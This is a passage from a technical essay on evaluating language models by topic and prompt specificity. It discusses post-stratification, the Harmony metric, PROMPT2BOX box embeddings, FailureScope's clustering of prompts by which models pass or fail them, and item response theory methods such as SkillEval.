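Statisticians call this kind of reweighting *post-stratification*, and it is already used to test language models. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) applies it to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users give mostly when something has gone wrong. It cites one deployment where the raw ratings put quality at 34% and the corrected estimate was 83%. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) addresses a problem closer to this one. It rewrites benchmark prompts in different styles, but rewriting can fail more often for hard questions, which leaves too many easy ones. It therefore groups prompts by difficulty, using the average score of all the tested models, and weights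 each group by its share of the original benchmark. Averaging over models prevents one model's unusual failures from making a prompt count as hard.

To do the same with specificity, a developer needs a specificity label for every prompt, which a language model can supply. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge each prompt on several qualities, including specificity. For specificity, GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the prompt asks for a well-defined output without ambiguity, which is different from counting requirements. For example, "What is 7 times 8?" is unambiguous but contains very few requirements. A developer could use the same procedure but would have to ask the model to count requirements instead.

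Medical researchers also need labels. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate testing on relevant subsets, and notes that this requires data identifying them. But according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the labels available to developers don't always match how imaging systems fail.

The developer also needs enough prompts in each *cell*, meaning one topic at one level of specificity. For the recipe cell with 1 pass in 10, the 95% confidence interval includes true pass rates as high as 45%. A rate of 45% would still be far below the 90% for general recipes, but it might be a much less urgent problem. Reweighting can also increase the noise. Poetry has only 20 specific prompts, which count for a fifth of its raw score and half of its adjusted score, so the standard error, the typical size of a chance error,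 rises from about 3.5 points to 5.7.

Fifty topics at three levels make 150 cells. Putting 30 prompts in each cell takes 4,500 prompts, and real collections are never spread that evenly. Near-duplicates also reduce the information in each cell. At the upper end of the range that Llewellyn and colleagues found, 30 prompts would carry about as much information as five independent ones.

In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests by type of task. To avoid relying on small samples, they left out any comparison in which an agent had fewer than 10 requests of a type. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. Codex had a higher overall acceptance rate than Devin (77.9% against 61.6%). Devin was ahead on tests (64.7% to 59.6%), but that difference wasn't significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.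 Codex had a significant lead on bug fixes (83.0% to 45.6%). Differences in the mix of tasks therefore can't explain all of Codex's overall lead, though the overall rates alone could not have ruled that out.

With hundreds of clusters, a developer may want one figure that warns when an average is unrepresentative. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose such a figure for whole benchmarks and call it Harmony. They divide a benchmark into parts and give part i a weight

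pᵢ ∝ wᵢ exp(−((sᵢ − μ) / b)²),

where wᵢ is the part's share of the questions, sᵢ is the model's score on it, μ is the overall average, and b reflects how widely the scores vary. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, scaled to run from 0, when one part has all the weight, to 1, when the weights are equal. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions from over-represented parts, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark with lower Harmony, shifted substantially.

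When the recipe cluster is split by its two levels of specificity, its Harmony is about 0.17. Even if the model did equally well on both levels, Harmony would be only 0.47, because one level has 90 prompts and the other has 10. A low value is a good reason to look at the separate scores, but it doesn't establish a weakness.

### Choosing the common mix

Model X is better than model Y on both general and specific prompts, so X has the higher average whenever both are tested on the same mix. The choice of mix can change which model leads when each is better on one kind of prompt. If X instead passed 95% of general prompts and 30% of specific ones, and Y passed 80% and 60%, X would lead by 82% to 76% in a mix with 80% general prompts. With 20% general prompts, Y would lead by 64% to 43%. The two models would tie if two-thirds of the prompts were general.

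Two models often change order from one subject to another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions in 54 benchmarks and tested 15 open-weight models. In English, 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. A developer who reweights the prompts still has to decide which ones matter most, but must make that decision openly.

### What the argument assumes

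The argument against topic averages depends on topic clusters containing prompts of different specificity, and on specificity affecting how well the model does. If all the prompts in a cluster were equally specific, its average would be accurate for that level of specificity, and if specificity made no difference, the mix wouldn't matter. Both premises are empirical and open to dispute, although Bhuiya and colleagues cite several studies in which added requirements made prompts harder.

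The false alarm also happens only when the mix of prompts differs between topics. If each topic had contained 50 prompts of each kind, travel planning and poetry would both have scored 65%, and the developer would have treated them alike. A hidden weakness can arise even when every topic has the same mix.

How much this matters depends on how far specific prompts lower the pass rate. If they lowered it by 5 points instead of 50, travel planning would score 3 points below poetry, and few teams would change their plans over that.

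### When the low average is correct

If the 80 specific travel prompts are there because people planning trips really do send requests full of dates, budgets and dietary needs, then the model fails those people half the time and 50% is the correct score. The adjusted score of 65% would describe a mix of requests that hardly any of them send.

Statistics alone can't determine which figure to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with birth control pills, which can cause blood clots directly but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Someone who wants to know the pill's overall effect shouldn't analyze pregnant women and other women separately, because preventing pregnancy is part of what the pill does. Travel planning may be similar, in that the topic itself brings requirements. A developer who asks how well the model serves people planning trips should leave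 those requirements in, but one who asks whether the model knows less about travel than about poetry should compare prompts that are equally specific.

For the question about users, the weights should come from real traffic. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends "exposure reweighting", which means weighting benchmark scores by how often users send each kind of task. In its mathematical model, users spend more of their time in the larger gaps in a system's knowledge, where its answers are also least certain. A benchmark that counts every gap once therefore understates the average uncertainty users face, by a factor of two in the model's basic version.

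Exposure reweighting can lower a score as well as raise it. If most real requests for poems were also specific, but the test set did not reflect this, poetry's 80% would be misleading. Reweighting to the same 20-to-80 mix as travel planning would lower it to 50%. The developer would then have two low-scoring topics, but buying more travel guides or poems would be the wrong fix for either, because the model fails specific prompts equally often in both.

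## Representing a prompt as a region so that specificity shows

To score general and specific prompts separately, a developer needs to know how specific each prompt is. Bhuiya and colleagues' method, PROMPT2BOX, includes this information in the prompt's embedding. An ordinary embedding is a point, but a *box embedding* is a rectangular region, so it has a size as well as a position. Prompts on similar subjects get boxes in the same part of the space. A more specific prompt gets a smaller box, which ideally lies inside the boxes of all the prompts it entails.

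The researchers suggest reading a prompt's box as V(A), the set of valid answers described earlier, so the box should shrink with each new requirement. This is more of an analogy than a measurement, because nobody can count the valid answers to "Write a story", and the encoder receives no such count.

### The geometry on a flat example

The method stores a box as two lists of numbers, a centre and a width. On each axis, the box runs from the centre minus the width to the centre plus the width, so the "width" is half the length of a side. Real boxes have 768 axes, but two are enough to show how they work. The table uses three of the four requests from the robot romance example, labelled with the same letters that Bhuiya and colleagues use. The coordinates are invented.

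| Prompt | Horizontal side | Vertical side | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a romantic adventure of a robot and a person, about 500 words | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| B: a robot's adventure | 1 to 6 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 10 |
| D: a romantic story | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 16 |

The *volume* of a box, Vol(a), is the product of its side lengths, which in two dimensions is its area. To find where two boxes overlap, take the larger of the two lower edges and the smaller of the two upper edges on each axis. The volume of the overlap is

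VolInt(a, b) = ∏ max(min(upperₐ, upper_b) − max(lowerₐ, lower_b), 0),

where the product runs over all the axes. A gap on any axis makes it zero. PROMPT2BOX uses this volume as its measure of similarity, in place of the cosine. B and D overlap from 1 to 4 horizontally and from 0.5 to 2.5 vertically, so their similarity is 3 × 2 = 6.

The *entailment score* is the share of one box that lies inside another:

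p(b | a) = VolInt(a, b) / Vol(a).

All of A lies inside D, so p(D | A) = 2/2 = 1, while p(A | D) = 2/16 = 0.125. The robot romance therefore entails the plain romance but not the reverse, which a cosine cannot show. A also lies inside B, so p(B | A) = 1. Neither B nor D entails the other, since p(D | B) = 0.6 and p(B | D) = 0.375.

A developer who compared only the regions' centres would get the misleading cluster again. A's centre is 0.5 from D's and 1.5 from B's, so a method that groups the nearest points would put the robot romance with the plain romance. Only the regions' edges show that A also belongs with the robot adventures.

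The overlap of two boxes is always a box, so boxes suit requests that combine requirements. The region shared by B and D stands for robot adventures that are also romances, and A lies inside it because A adds a length and a second character. Other requests fit less well. The answers to "Write a story that is not a romance", for example, would fill the space outside D, which isn't a box.

When similarity is measured by overlap, two nearly identical but very specific prompts can count as less alike than two loosely related general ones, because two boxes can't share more than the volume of the smaller one. For example, A's similarity to itself is 2, while B and D have a similarity of 6.

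Small differences also compound across the 768 axes. If 99% of a box's width lies inside another box on every axis, its entailment score with exact edges is only 0.99⁷⁶⁸, or about 0.0004. The soft edges used in training reduce this effect, but it is still safer to use the scores to rank pairs than to read them as probabilities.

### Why boxes and not points or cones

Box embeddings are older than language-model testing. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced them to represent facts such as "every dog is a mammal". Containment suits such facts because it is transitive. If the box for dogs lies inside the box for mammals, and the box for mammals lies inside the box for animals, then the box for dogs lies inside the box for animals. Entailment between prompts is also transitive, so containment suits it too.

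Earlier methods used cones, regions that start at a point and extend to infinity. Any two of these cones overlap, and Vilnis and colleagues proved that under a broad class of probability measures this rules out negative correlation. For example, learning that something is a plant could never lower the model's probability that it is a dog. Boxes are bounded on every side, so two boxes don't have to overlap. The regions that represent prompts must also be able to stay separate, since no answer can satisfy both "Reply only in French" and "Reply only in English".

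Another group came to boxes from the problem of extending product catalogues and other taxonomies. Jiang, Yao and colleagues, in *A Single Vector Is Not Enough*, argue that points can't show which of two things is a kind of the other. That is true if the only thing anyone computes from the points is a distance or an angle. But a vector also has a length, and a developer could let longer vectors stand for more specific prompts. Bhuiya and colleagues tested this alternative under the name CSDelta, which scores entailment from a to b as

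cos(a, b) × (‖a‖₁ − ‖b‖₁),

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in a. The score is positive when the vectors point in similar directions and a is the longer one. They also tested hyperbolic embeddings, which place points in a curved space where the room available grows very quickly with distance from the centre. Such a space suits trees, with a few general items near the middle and many specific ones further out.

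### Soft edges for training

The PROMPT2BOX encoder starts from MPNet, an existing text-embedding network. Two small networks turn MPNet's output into a centre and a width, and they increase the number of parameters by about 2%. The encoder learns by gradient descent, making many small changes to its parameters, each in the direction that most reduces the error.

Exact edges interfere with this. If two boxes should overlap but lie apart, their overlap is zero, and it stays zero when either box moves slightly, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. If one box lies wrongly inside another, shifting either of them slightly also leaves the overlap unchanged. Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, set out these cases and proposed the remedy that PROMPT2BOX adopts. (Dasgupta and Andrew McCallum worked on both projects.)

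The remedy treats every edge as a random position that follows a Gumbel distribution, and replaces the overlap with its expected value. Dasgupta and colleagues chose this distribution because the larger of two Gumbel variables with the same spread is again a Gumbel variable, and a mirrored version has the same property for the smaller of two. The edges of an overlap therefore follow the same kind of distribution as the edges of the original boxes, which leads to a formula for the expected length. PROMPT2BOX uses a simple approximation:

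soft length = β log(1 + e^(x/β)),

where x is the exact length of the overlap on one axis, or minus the size of the gap if there is one, and β sets how soft the edges are. PROMPT2BOX sets β to 1 for volumes. Two boxes that are 2 apart on an axis then have a soft overlap of 0.13, and moving them to 1 apart raises it to 0.31. The gradient now shows that moving them together helps.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained two boxes that crossed like a plus sign to overlap less. An older smoothing method made both boxes thinner, while the Gumbel version separated them. On WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy, they trained on the direct links between nouns and tested on the implied ones. F1 was 45.4% with the older boxes and 51.2% with Gumbel boxes, compared with 43.0% for a cone method and 28.9% and 32.2% for two hyperbolic methods. Penalizing very large boxes narrowed the gap, to 60.2% for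 the older boxes and 62.6% for Gumbel boxes.

PROMPT2BOX uses a separate softness setting of only 0.001 to find the edges of an overlap. At that value, the outer of two nested boxes has almost no influence on the overlap wherever its edge is more than about 0.005 from the inner box's edge. The smoothing therefore helps boxes that lie apart much more than boxes that are wrongly nested, unless the boxes are very small or some of their edges nearly coincide. Some edges probably do nearly coincide, since the boxes have 768 axes.

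### The training data

Few datasets record which prompts entail which, and Bhuiya and colleagues think this is why nobody had represented prompts as boxes before. They assembled 203,138 training examples from five sources. Each example pairs an anchor text with a match, and the encoder has to score the match above the other texts in the batch.

The encoder learns from 50,000 examples in Infinity Instruct, a collection of prompts with responses. It learns to make a prompt's box overlap with the box of its own response and not with the boxes of other responses. This teaches the encoder about subject matter, but not about which of two prompts is more specific.

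The encoder first learns which box should lie inside which from 50,000 examples based on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that people labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing an instrument", so the first sentence's box should lie inside the second's. A neutral sentence such as "The man is famous" may be on the same subject, but the encoder must not place the guitar sentence's box inside its box.

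Because these are statements and prompts are requests, the team also needed examples of entailment between requests. They took real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one in steps until it was as general as possible. In the example from the instructions, a request for a C++ program that checks whether a country borders the Mediterranean ends up as a request for code that performs a task. This produced 20,000 chains of 4 to 10 prompts each, from which the team drew 50,000 examples. GPT-4.1 also had to keep the rewritten prompts about as long as the originals or slightly shorter, which makes it harder for the encoder to rely on length alone. The quality of the chains depends on how well GPT-4.1 judges what counts as more general.

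SURI, a set of long writing tasks, provided the remaining large group of 50,000. Each task has a main goal and about ten constraints, and the team created prompts by combining the goal with different subsets of the constraints. Two such prompts may share a parent without either entailing the other, like "Write an adventure story" and "Write a story about a robot". These siblings serve as negative examples, which teach the encoder that two boxes can lie inside the same larger box without either containing the other.

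After training on these four sources, the encoder learned entailment but became noticeably worse at similarity. Bhuiya and colleagues suspected that it was placing the datasets in separate parts of the space, so they added 3,138 examples linking them. For each example, they took a prompt from Infinity Instruct, searched for similar WildChat prompts, and had GPT-4.1 choose the most specific rewritten version that the Infinity Instruct prompt entails. In an example from GPT-4.1's instructions, the prompt asks for a 1,500-word essay in APA style on workplace socialisation with at least ten sources, and the correct choice is "Write an essay with sources and citations on a topic".

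### What the encoder learned

The researchers tested the encoder in three ways. FollowBench contains groups of instructions that add constraints level by level, and the encoder has to retrieve a more specific instruction from the same group as the query. STS-B contains sentence pairs that people rated for similarity, and the test measures the rank correlation between the encoder's scores and those ratings. The SURI test uses prompts held out of training and measures how often the encoder ranks a truly entailed pair above a false one. The vector model used for comparison also started from MPNet and was trained on the same data, but it treated entailing prompts as merely similar.

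| Model | FollowBench | STS-B | SURI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 0.640 | 0.835 | 0.725 |
| Vectors, no entailment data | 0.627 | 0.704 | 0.539 |
| Boxes | 0.738 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| Boxes, no entailment data | 0.687 | 0.727 | 0.640 |
| Boxes, no linking examples | 0.775 | 0.661 | 0.787 |
| CSDelta | 0.012 | 0.757 | 0.950 |

The FollowBench result is the best evidence that boxes help show which of two related prompts is more specific. With 688 queries, their lead of almost ten points over vectors is unlikely to be chance. The vectors' score of 0.640 also overstates how well they capture specificity, because every other instruction in a group is more specific than the lowest one. Suppose each group had five levels and every level except the top one served as a query. A method that always found the right group but picked a neighbouring level at random would be right every time from the lowest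 level and half the time from the other three, for a score of 0.625. On the same assumptions, the boxes' score of 0.738 means they pick the more specific neighbour about 65% of the time when the query has a neighbour on each side, which is a real improvement but far from reliable.

Both the box shape and the entailment data improved scores. Without the data, boxes beat vectors on FollowBench by 0.060, and adding the data improved the boxes by another 0.051 but the vectors by only 0.013. On SURI, the data mattered much more than the shape. The data raised the vectors from 0.539, not much better than guessing between two options, to 0.725, close to the boxes' 0.750.

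The boxes capture similarity less well than the vectors, scoring 0.760 on STS-B against 0.835. This gap probably comes from how each model uses the entailment data rather than from the odd behaviour of overlap as a measure, because without that data the boxes score slightly higher (0.727 to 0.704). The vector model treats every entailing pair as another example of two similar texts, and its score rises by 0.131 when the data is added. The box model uses the same pairs to learn containment, and its score rises by only 0.033.

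The linking examples involve the same trade-off. They make up about 1.5% of the training data, but leaving them out lowers the STS-B score by 0.099 and raises both other scores. Bhuiya and colleagues kept them for most later experiments because the version with them was the most balanced. A developer who already has good topic labels might prefer the version without them.

CSDelta has by far the best score on SURI and almost the worst possible score on FollowBench, probably because its formula can let length outweigh similarity. If a query has length 10, a related, slightly more specific prompt with a cosine of 0.9 and length 11 scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while an unrelated prompt with a cosine of 0.2 and length 30 scores 0.2 × 20 = 4. In a search through many prompts, a few very long vectors can therefore rank first for nearly every query. The SURI test compares only a few prompts at a time,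 so length alone is often enough to identify the right one. Hyperbolic embeddings showed a milder form of this split, doing better than boxes on SURI but worse on FollowBench. Ordinary vectors can therefore hold information about specificity, contrary to the strongest version of the argument for boxes, but boxes are better at combining that information with subject matter in a single search.

### A map in two dimensions

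Nobody can look at a 768-dimensional box, so Bhuiya and colleagues developed Box-SNE, which draws the boxes on a flat map. It adapts stochastic neighbour embedding, a method for placing points on a map so that close neighbours stay close. For each prompt i, Box-SNE converts its relationships with all the others into shares that add up to 1:

p(j | i) = s(i, j) / Σₖ s(i, k),

where s is either the overlap or the entailment score. It computes the same shares for the boxes on the map and adjusts the map until the two sets of shares are as close as possible, giving overlap a weight of 0.8 and entailment a weight of 0.2. In early attempts, the flat boxes collapsed into thin slivers. The team then gave each box a single width for both axes, so every box on the map is a square. B, which is 5 by 2 in the flat example, could not keep its shape.

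The first map shows 150 prompts each from WildChat, UltraFeedback and WildBench. WildBench is a selection of harder and more specific prompts from WildChat, and its boxes are consistently smaller. On a standard map of the vectors, the three collections are hard to distinguish. The comparison is a useful check because the researchers knew beforehand which collection should be the most specific, but it is a fairly easy test because the encoder had trained on rewritten WildChat prompts.

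The ranking of prompts by volume on this map had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking in the full space. The correlations for overlap and entailment were 0.87 and 0.84. On the maps of Llama 2 7B and 70B, the correlation for volume was 0.73. A developer who sees a small low-scoring square inside a large high-scoring one should therefore check the original entailment score before drawing conclusions.

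The Llama maps also had a large area of multilingual prompts where both models mostly scored low. Grouping the prompts by topic would have revealed that weakness too.

### Which boxes merge first

Bhuiya and colleagues group the boxes by building a tree from the bottom up. Every prompt starts as its own cluster. The algorithm merges two clusters into the smallest box that encloses both, and repeats until one cluster remains. The groups depend on which pair it merges first, and the researchers describe two different rules for choosing that pair.

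According to the main text, the pair whose enclosing box is smallest merges first. The appendix instead defines a distance between two clusters:

distance(a, b) = Vol(enclosing box) − Vol(a ∪ b),

where Vol(a ∪ b) = Vol(a) + Vol(b) − VolInt(a, b) is the volume that the two boxes cover together. The distance is thus the empty space that a merger would add. The two rules disagree on the flat example.

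| Pair | Enclosing box | Covered by the two boxes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A and D | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| B and D | 24 | 20 | 4 |

Under the main-text rule, A merges with B because their enclosing box is the smallest, with a size of 10. This gives the group that Bhuiya and colleagues want, the two robot adventures on which the model does badly. The plain romance, D, joins later. Under the appendix rule, A is equally close to B and D. If the tie is broken in favor of D, the robot romance and the plain romance form a cluster, and the developer gets the same misleading "romantic stories" group that the method was supposed to prevent.

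The distance is zero whenever one box lies inside another, because the outer box is then both the enclosing box and the volume covered. The tie therefore doesn't depend on these particular numbers. The box for a prompt such as "Write something" should contain nearly every other box, and it would be at distance zero from all of those.

The comparison between the enclosing box and the covered volume comes from Vilnis and colleagues, who used it in training to pull together boxes that did not yet overlap. They state that the two volumes are equal only if the boxes are identical, but the volumes are also equal when one box contains the other. This error is harmless in their method, which switches to the true overlap once the boxes overlap. It matters more for a merging rule, because nested pairs are the ones the rule has to order.

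Ties may be less common in practice than in the example, since a trained encoder rarely nests boxes perfectly. If A stuck out of each container by 5% of the container's horizontal side, its distance would be 0.6 from D and 0.25 from B, so it would merge with B. A small mismatch adds more empty space to a large box than to a small one, so the appendix rule will often merge a box with the more specific container. Anyone reusing the method should still check the released code for the rule that produced the published trees.

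### Specificity in the finished trees

If the trees reflect specificity, the more specific of two related prompts should usually sit deeper. The researchers built trees of 500 prompts and paired each prompt with two of its close neighbours. They used GPT-5.1-mini to judge which prompt in each pair had more constraints. For each pair, a tree got 1 point if the more specific prompt was deeper and 0.5 if both were at the same depth. Box trees scored 70.0% and vector trees 52.7%. A tree with every prompt at the same depth would score 50%.

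The description of the scoring is inconsistent. It assigns −1 to a pair in the wrong order, but the team reversed the vector trees' score whenever that raised it, using a formula that is correct only if such a pair scores 0. With either value, correctly ordered pairs in the box trees outnumber wrongly ordered ones by at least 40% of all pairs.

Part of this success comes from the merging rule. An enclosing box is at least as large as the largest box inside it, so under the main-text rule a general prompt with a large box merges late and ends up near the top. Ward's method, which the team used for the vectors, has nothing that would push general prompts upwards. The result is therefore good evidence that a box's volume reflects how specific its prompt is, but it doesn't show that the groups are better.

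People found the same judgement difficult. Four annotators labelled 50 pairs of prompts as "more specific", "less specific" or "equally specific". Two annotators agreed 45.3% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Prompts that don't come from a common original are hard to rank. For example, the researchers mention the difficulty of deciding whether writing an article is more specific than writing an essay. Box trees matched the combined human labels 66.2% of the time, GPT-5.1-mini 56.3% and vector trees 37.2%. With only 50 pairs, the difference between box trees and GPT-5.1-mini could easily be chance, but the difference between box trees and vector trees is too large to explain that way.

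Even with perfect boxes, a tree loses some of the entailment structure. The robot romance entails both the robot adventure and the plain romance, but it can merge with only one of them first. The developer sees only that relationship in the tree and has to recover the other from the entailment scores.

A tree of boxes also keeps prompts on different subjects apart. The 500-word romance between rival bakers on a sinking ferry would lie inside the box for romantic stories but well away from the robots. If the model fails on both prompts because it loses track of many requirements at once, the two failures will probably end up in separate clusters, as will similar failures on Python and travel planning. A developer can still use box volume as the missing specificity label and compare prompts with small and large boxes within each subject. This works only if models score lower on prompts with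 smaller boxes, as Bhuiya and colleagues report.

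## Grouping prompts by how models perform on them

Embeddings, whether points or boxes, come from a prompt's text alone. Some researchers think prompts should instead be grouped by how models perform on them. If the same models pass two prompts and the rest fail both, the prompts probably require something in common, even if their topics differ.

A prompt's *pass/fail signature* is the record of which models pass it and which fail it. Suppose four models answer the following prompts (the results are invented).

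| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a romantic story | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Write a 500-word romance between rival bakers on a sinking ferry | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Plan a trip to Rome | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Plan three days in Rome for a vegetarian in a wheelchair with 200 euros | pass | pass | fail | fail |

Grouping the prompts by signature puts the two general prompts in one group and the two specific ones in another, so a developer can see that models 3 and 4 fail demanding requests on both subjects. Topic clustering would instead group the romances together and the trips together.

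However, models 3 and 4 may fail because they lose track of requirements, or because they are weaker models that fail anything hard. Their results would look the same in both cases.

### How FailureScope forms its groups

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped tasks by signatures like these. The 2,664 tasks came from six public benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of Python problems (HumanEval and MBPP), school arithmetic (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and IFEval, which tests whether answers meet checkable requirements such as a word count. Saban used results from 18 models, twelve of them older open models with results in a public archive. Saban treated four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic as the "frontier" models and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of these four failed.

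Each task then has two vectors. One is an ordinary embedding of its text, and the other is its signature, a list of 18 numbers with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Saban scales both to length 1 and joins them:

combined vector = [α × text embedding, (1 − α) × signature].

Saban set α to 0.1. The squared distance between two tasks then weights the text by 0.1² = 0.01 and the signature by 0.9² = 0.81, so a difference in results counts 81 times as much as an equal difference in wording. The text mainly helps to separate tasks with the same signature. UMAP and HDBSCAN form the clusters, and GPT-5.4 names each cluster based on the five tasks nearest its centre.

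| α (weight on text) | Clusters | Clusters with tasks from several benchmarks | Tasks left out as noise | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (results only) | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% | 0.119 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 78.6% | 23.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 66.7% | 26.2% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 25.0% | 16.4% | 0.08 |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% | 0.09 |

Groups based on results cross subject boundaries far more often than groups based on text. (The exact figure of 86.7% is doubtful, since no whole number of clusters out of 25 gives it. It does match 13 out of 15, and Saban mentions an earlier version with 15 clusters.)

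Saban describes choosing α by its silhouette score, but α = 0.3 scores more than twice as high as the chosen setting. The chosen setting has the advantage of leaving out only 3% of the tasks. The silhouette score is a poor way to compare values of α, because changing α also changes the distances used to compute the score.

The main practical result is that a small sample of tasks can show which clusters a new model fails most often. Saban held out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the clusters by how often the held-out model failed their tasks. Kendall's tau measures how well this ranking matches the true one. It is the share of pairs of clusters in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, tau averaged 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. If there are no ties,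 about 90% of pairs were in the right order instead of 67%.

This comparison favours FailureScope because it ranks FailureScope's own clusters, and only FailureScope's sampling method ensures that the sample covers them. Spreading the sample across benchmarks gave a tau of 0.64 with 50 tasks and 0.76 with 100. FailureScope's tau fell to 0.74 with 100 tasks. A larger sample shouldn't do worse, so part of the peak at 50 is probably due to chance. The clusters are useful for spreading a small sample, but the experiment doesn't show that they describe a model's weaknesses better than topics do.

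Saban could also predict which clusters a held-out model would mostly fail, without testing the model on any tasks from those clusters. Copying the failure rates of the most similar model gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of all the models.

### Tasks that every frontier model failed

All four frontier models failed the same 836 of the 1,253 hard tasks. Their results can't distinguish these tasks, so we can group them only by their text and the results of the other 14 models.

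MMLU and MBPP supplied 809 of the 836, which suggests a fault in the scoring. According to Saban's counts, all four models failed 356 of the 500 MMLU questions, so none of them can have passed more than 28.8%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. But in *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4, one of the four, answered 88.73% of a sample of MMLU questions correctly. The results in Saban's business governance cluster are also odd, since GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks and the much older Llama 3 70B failed only 7%.

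When developers group prompts by how models perform on them, faulty scoring changes which prompts end up together. With topic clusters, it would lower a cluster's score without changing which prompts belong to it. But a large group of tasks that every model fails is easy to notice, and a developer who checks the scoring there first may avoid collecting data for a weakness that doesn't exist.

Missing results cause a similar problem. The twelve older models had no results for HumanEval, MBPP or IFEval, and 55.2% of entries in the results table were missing. Saban filled each gap with the model's average pass rate, so any two Python tasks have the same twelve numbers in their signatures, however those models would have performed. Some MMLU clusters, such as one on business ethics, also lack results from older models. If every frontier model failed both an ethics question and a Python task,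 the two can have almost the same signature, so some of the clusters that cross benchmarks may reflect gaps in the data. The clusters also depend a good deal on how the gaps are filled. When Saban used zeros instead, the silhouette rose from 0.119 to 0.774 and the number of clusters fell to 10.

### Kinds of failure or levels of difficulty

Saban tested whether the clusters reflect more than each model's overall pass rate. The test keeps every task's cluster label but separately shuffles each model's results among the tasks. This preserves each model's pass rate but removes any tendency of the models to fail the same tasks. In a rerun of the analysis, the silhouette was 0.140 before shuffling and averaged −0.085 afterwards, and none of the 1,000 shuffles reached 0.140.

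The test is easier to pass than it looks. The labels come from the unshuffled results, so the shuffled results never get a chance to form clusters of their own. Shuffling also destroys shared difficulty. Suppose a strong, a middling and a weak model answer prompts that differ only in difficulty. If chance plays no part, only four signatures can occur:

- all three models pass
- only the weak model fails
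- only the strong model passes
- all three models fail

Clustering these signatures would produce four tidy groups, one for each level of difficulty. Shuffling would break up these groups by creating prompts that the weak model passes and the strong one fails. The clusters would therefore pass Saban's test even though the prompts contain no distinct kinds of failure.

Several of the actual clusters look like levels of difficulty. In the scientific reasoning cluster, the four frontier models each failed 2% of the tasks, Llama 2 70B failed 78% and Llama 2 7B failed 88%. In the arithmetic cluster, the frontier models failed 24% to 28%, Llama 2 70B failed 77% and Llama 2 7B failed 96%. The business governance cluster breaks this pattern, but it is one of the clusters whose scoring is in doubt.

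A stricter test would simulate results for prompts that differ only in difficulty, cluster them, and check whether the real clusters are any tighter. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to do this. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives each language model i an ability θᵢ and each prompt j a difficulty bⱼ:

P(model i passes prompt j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

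A model whose ability equals a prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. A prompt's subject and specificity can affect the outcome only through its difficulty, bⱼ. If signatures simulated from this formula formed clusters as tight as FailureScope's, the real clusters would not be evidence of distinct kinds of failure.

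A single ability seems to explain much of how models perform. Arda and colleagues cite a study of about 5,000 models in which one factor accounted for 79% of the variance across benchmarks. On their own data, a two-parameter version of item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, predicted withheld answers with an AUC of 0.86. Their own method, SkillEval, gives each model 100 abilities instead of one but reached only 0.82. The comparison slightly favors the simpler method because it learns each question's difficulty separately, whereas SkillEval estimates difficulty from the text.

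Still, models differ in more than overall ability. When Arda and colleagues used SkillEval to choose a model for each of 1,905 new questions, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 61.6% when they always used the strongest model. Switching between models would not have helped if they differed only in overall ability. Some failures therefore differ in kind, but a developer can't assume that any particular cluster of signatures represents one of those kinds.

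### Estimating an ability for each skill

SkillEval avoids unnamed groups by taking its skills from the questions. GPT-4o mini lists the skills that each question requires, 2.9 on average, and a clustering step merges the 13,276 resulting phrases into 100 skills. Three annotators checked 780 pairs of a skill and a question, and the majority agreed in 83.6% of cases that the question required the skill. The results of the 3,811 models don't affect these groups. They serve only to estimate each model's ability on each skill:

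P(model i passes question j) = σ(f(aⱼ(θᵢ − dⱼ) ∘ qⱼ)).

Here θᵢ is a list of 100 abilities and dⱼ is a list of 100 difficulties. The list qⱼ has a 1 for each skill the question requires and a 0 for every other skill, so multiplying by it removes the skills that don't matter. aⱼ measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function f is a small neural network built so that more ability never lowers the predicted chance of passing, and σ turns its output into a probability.

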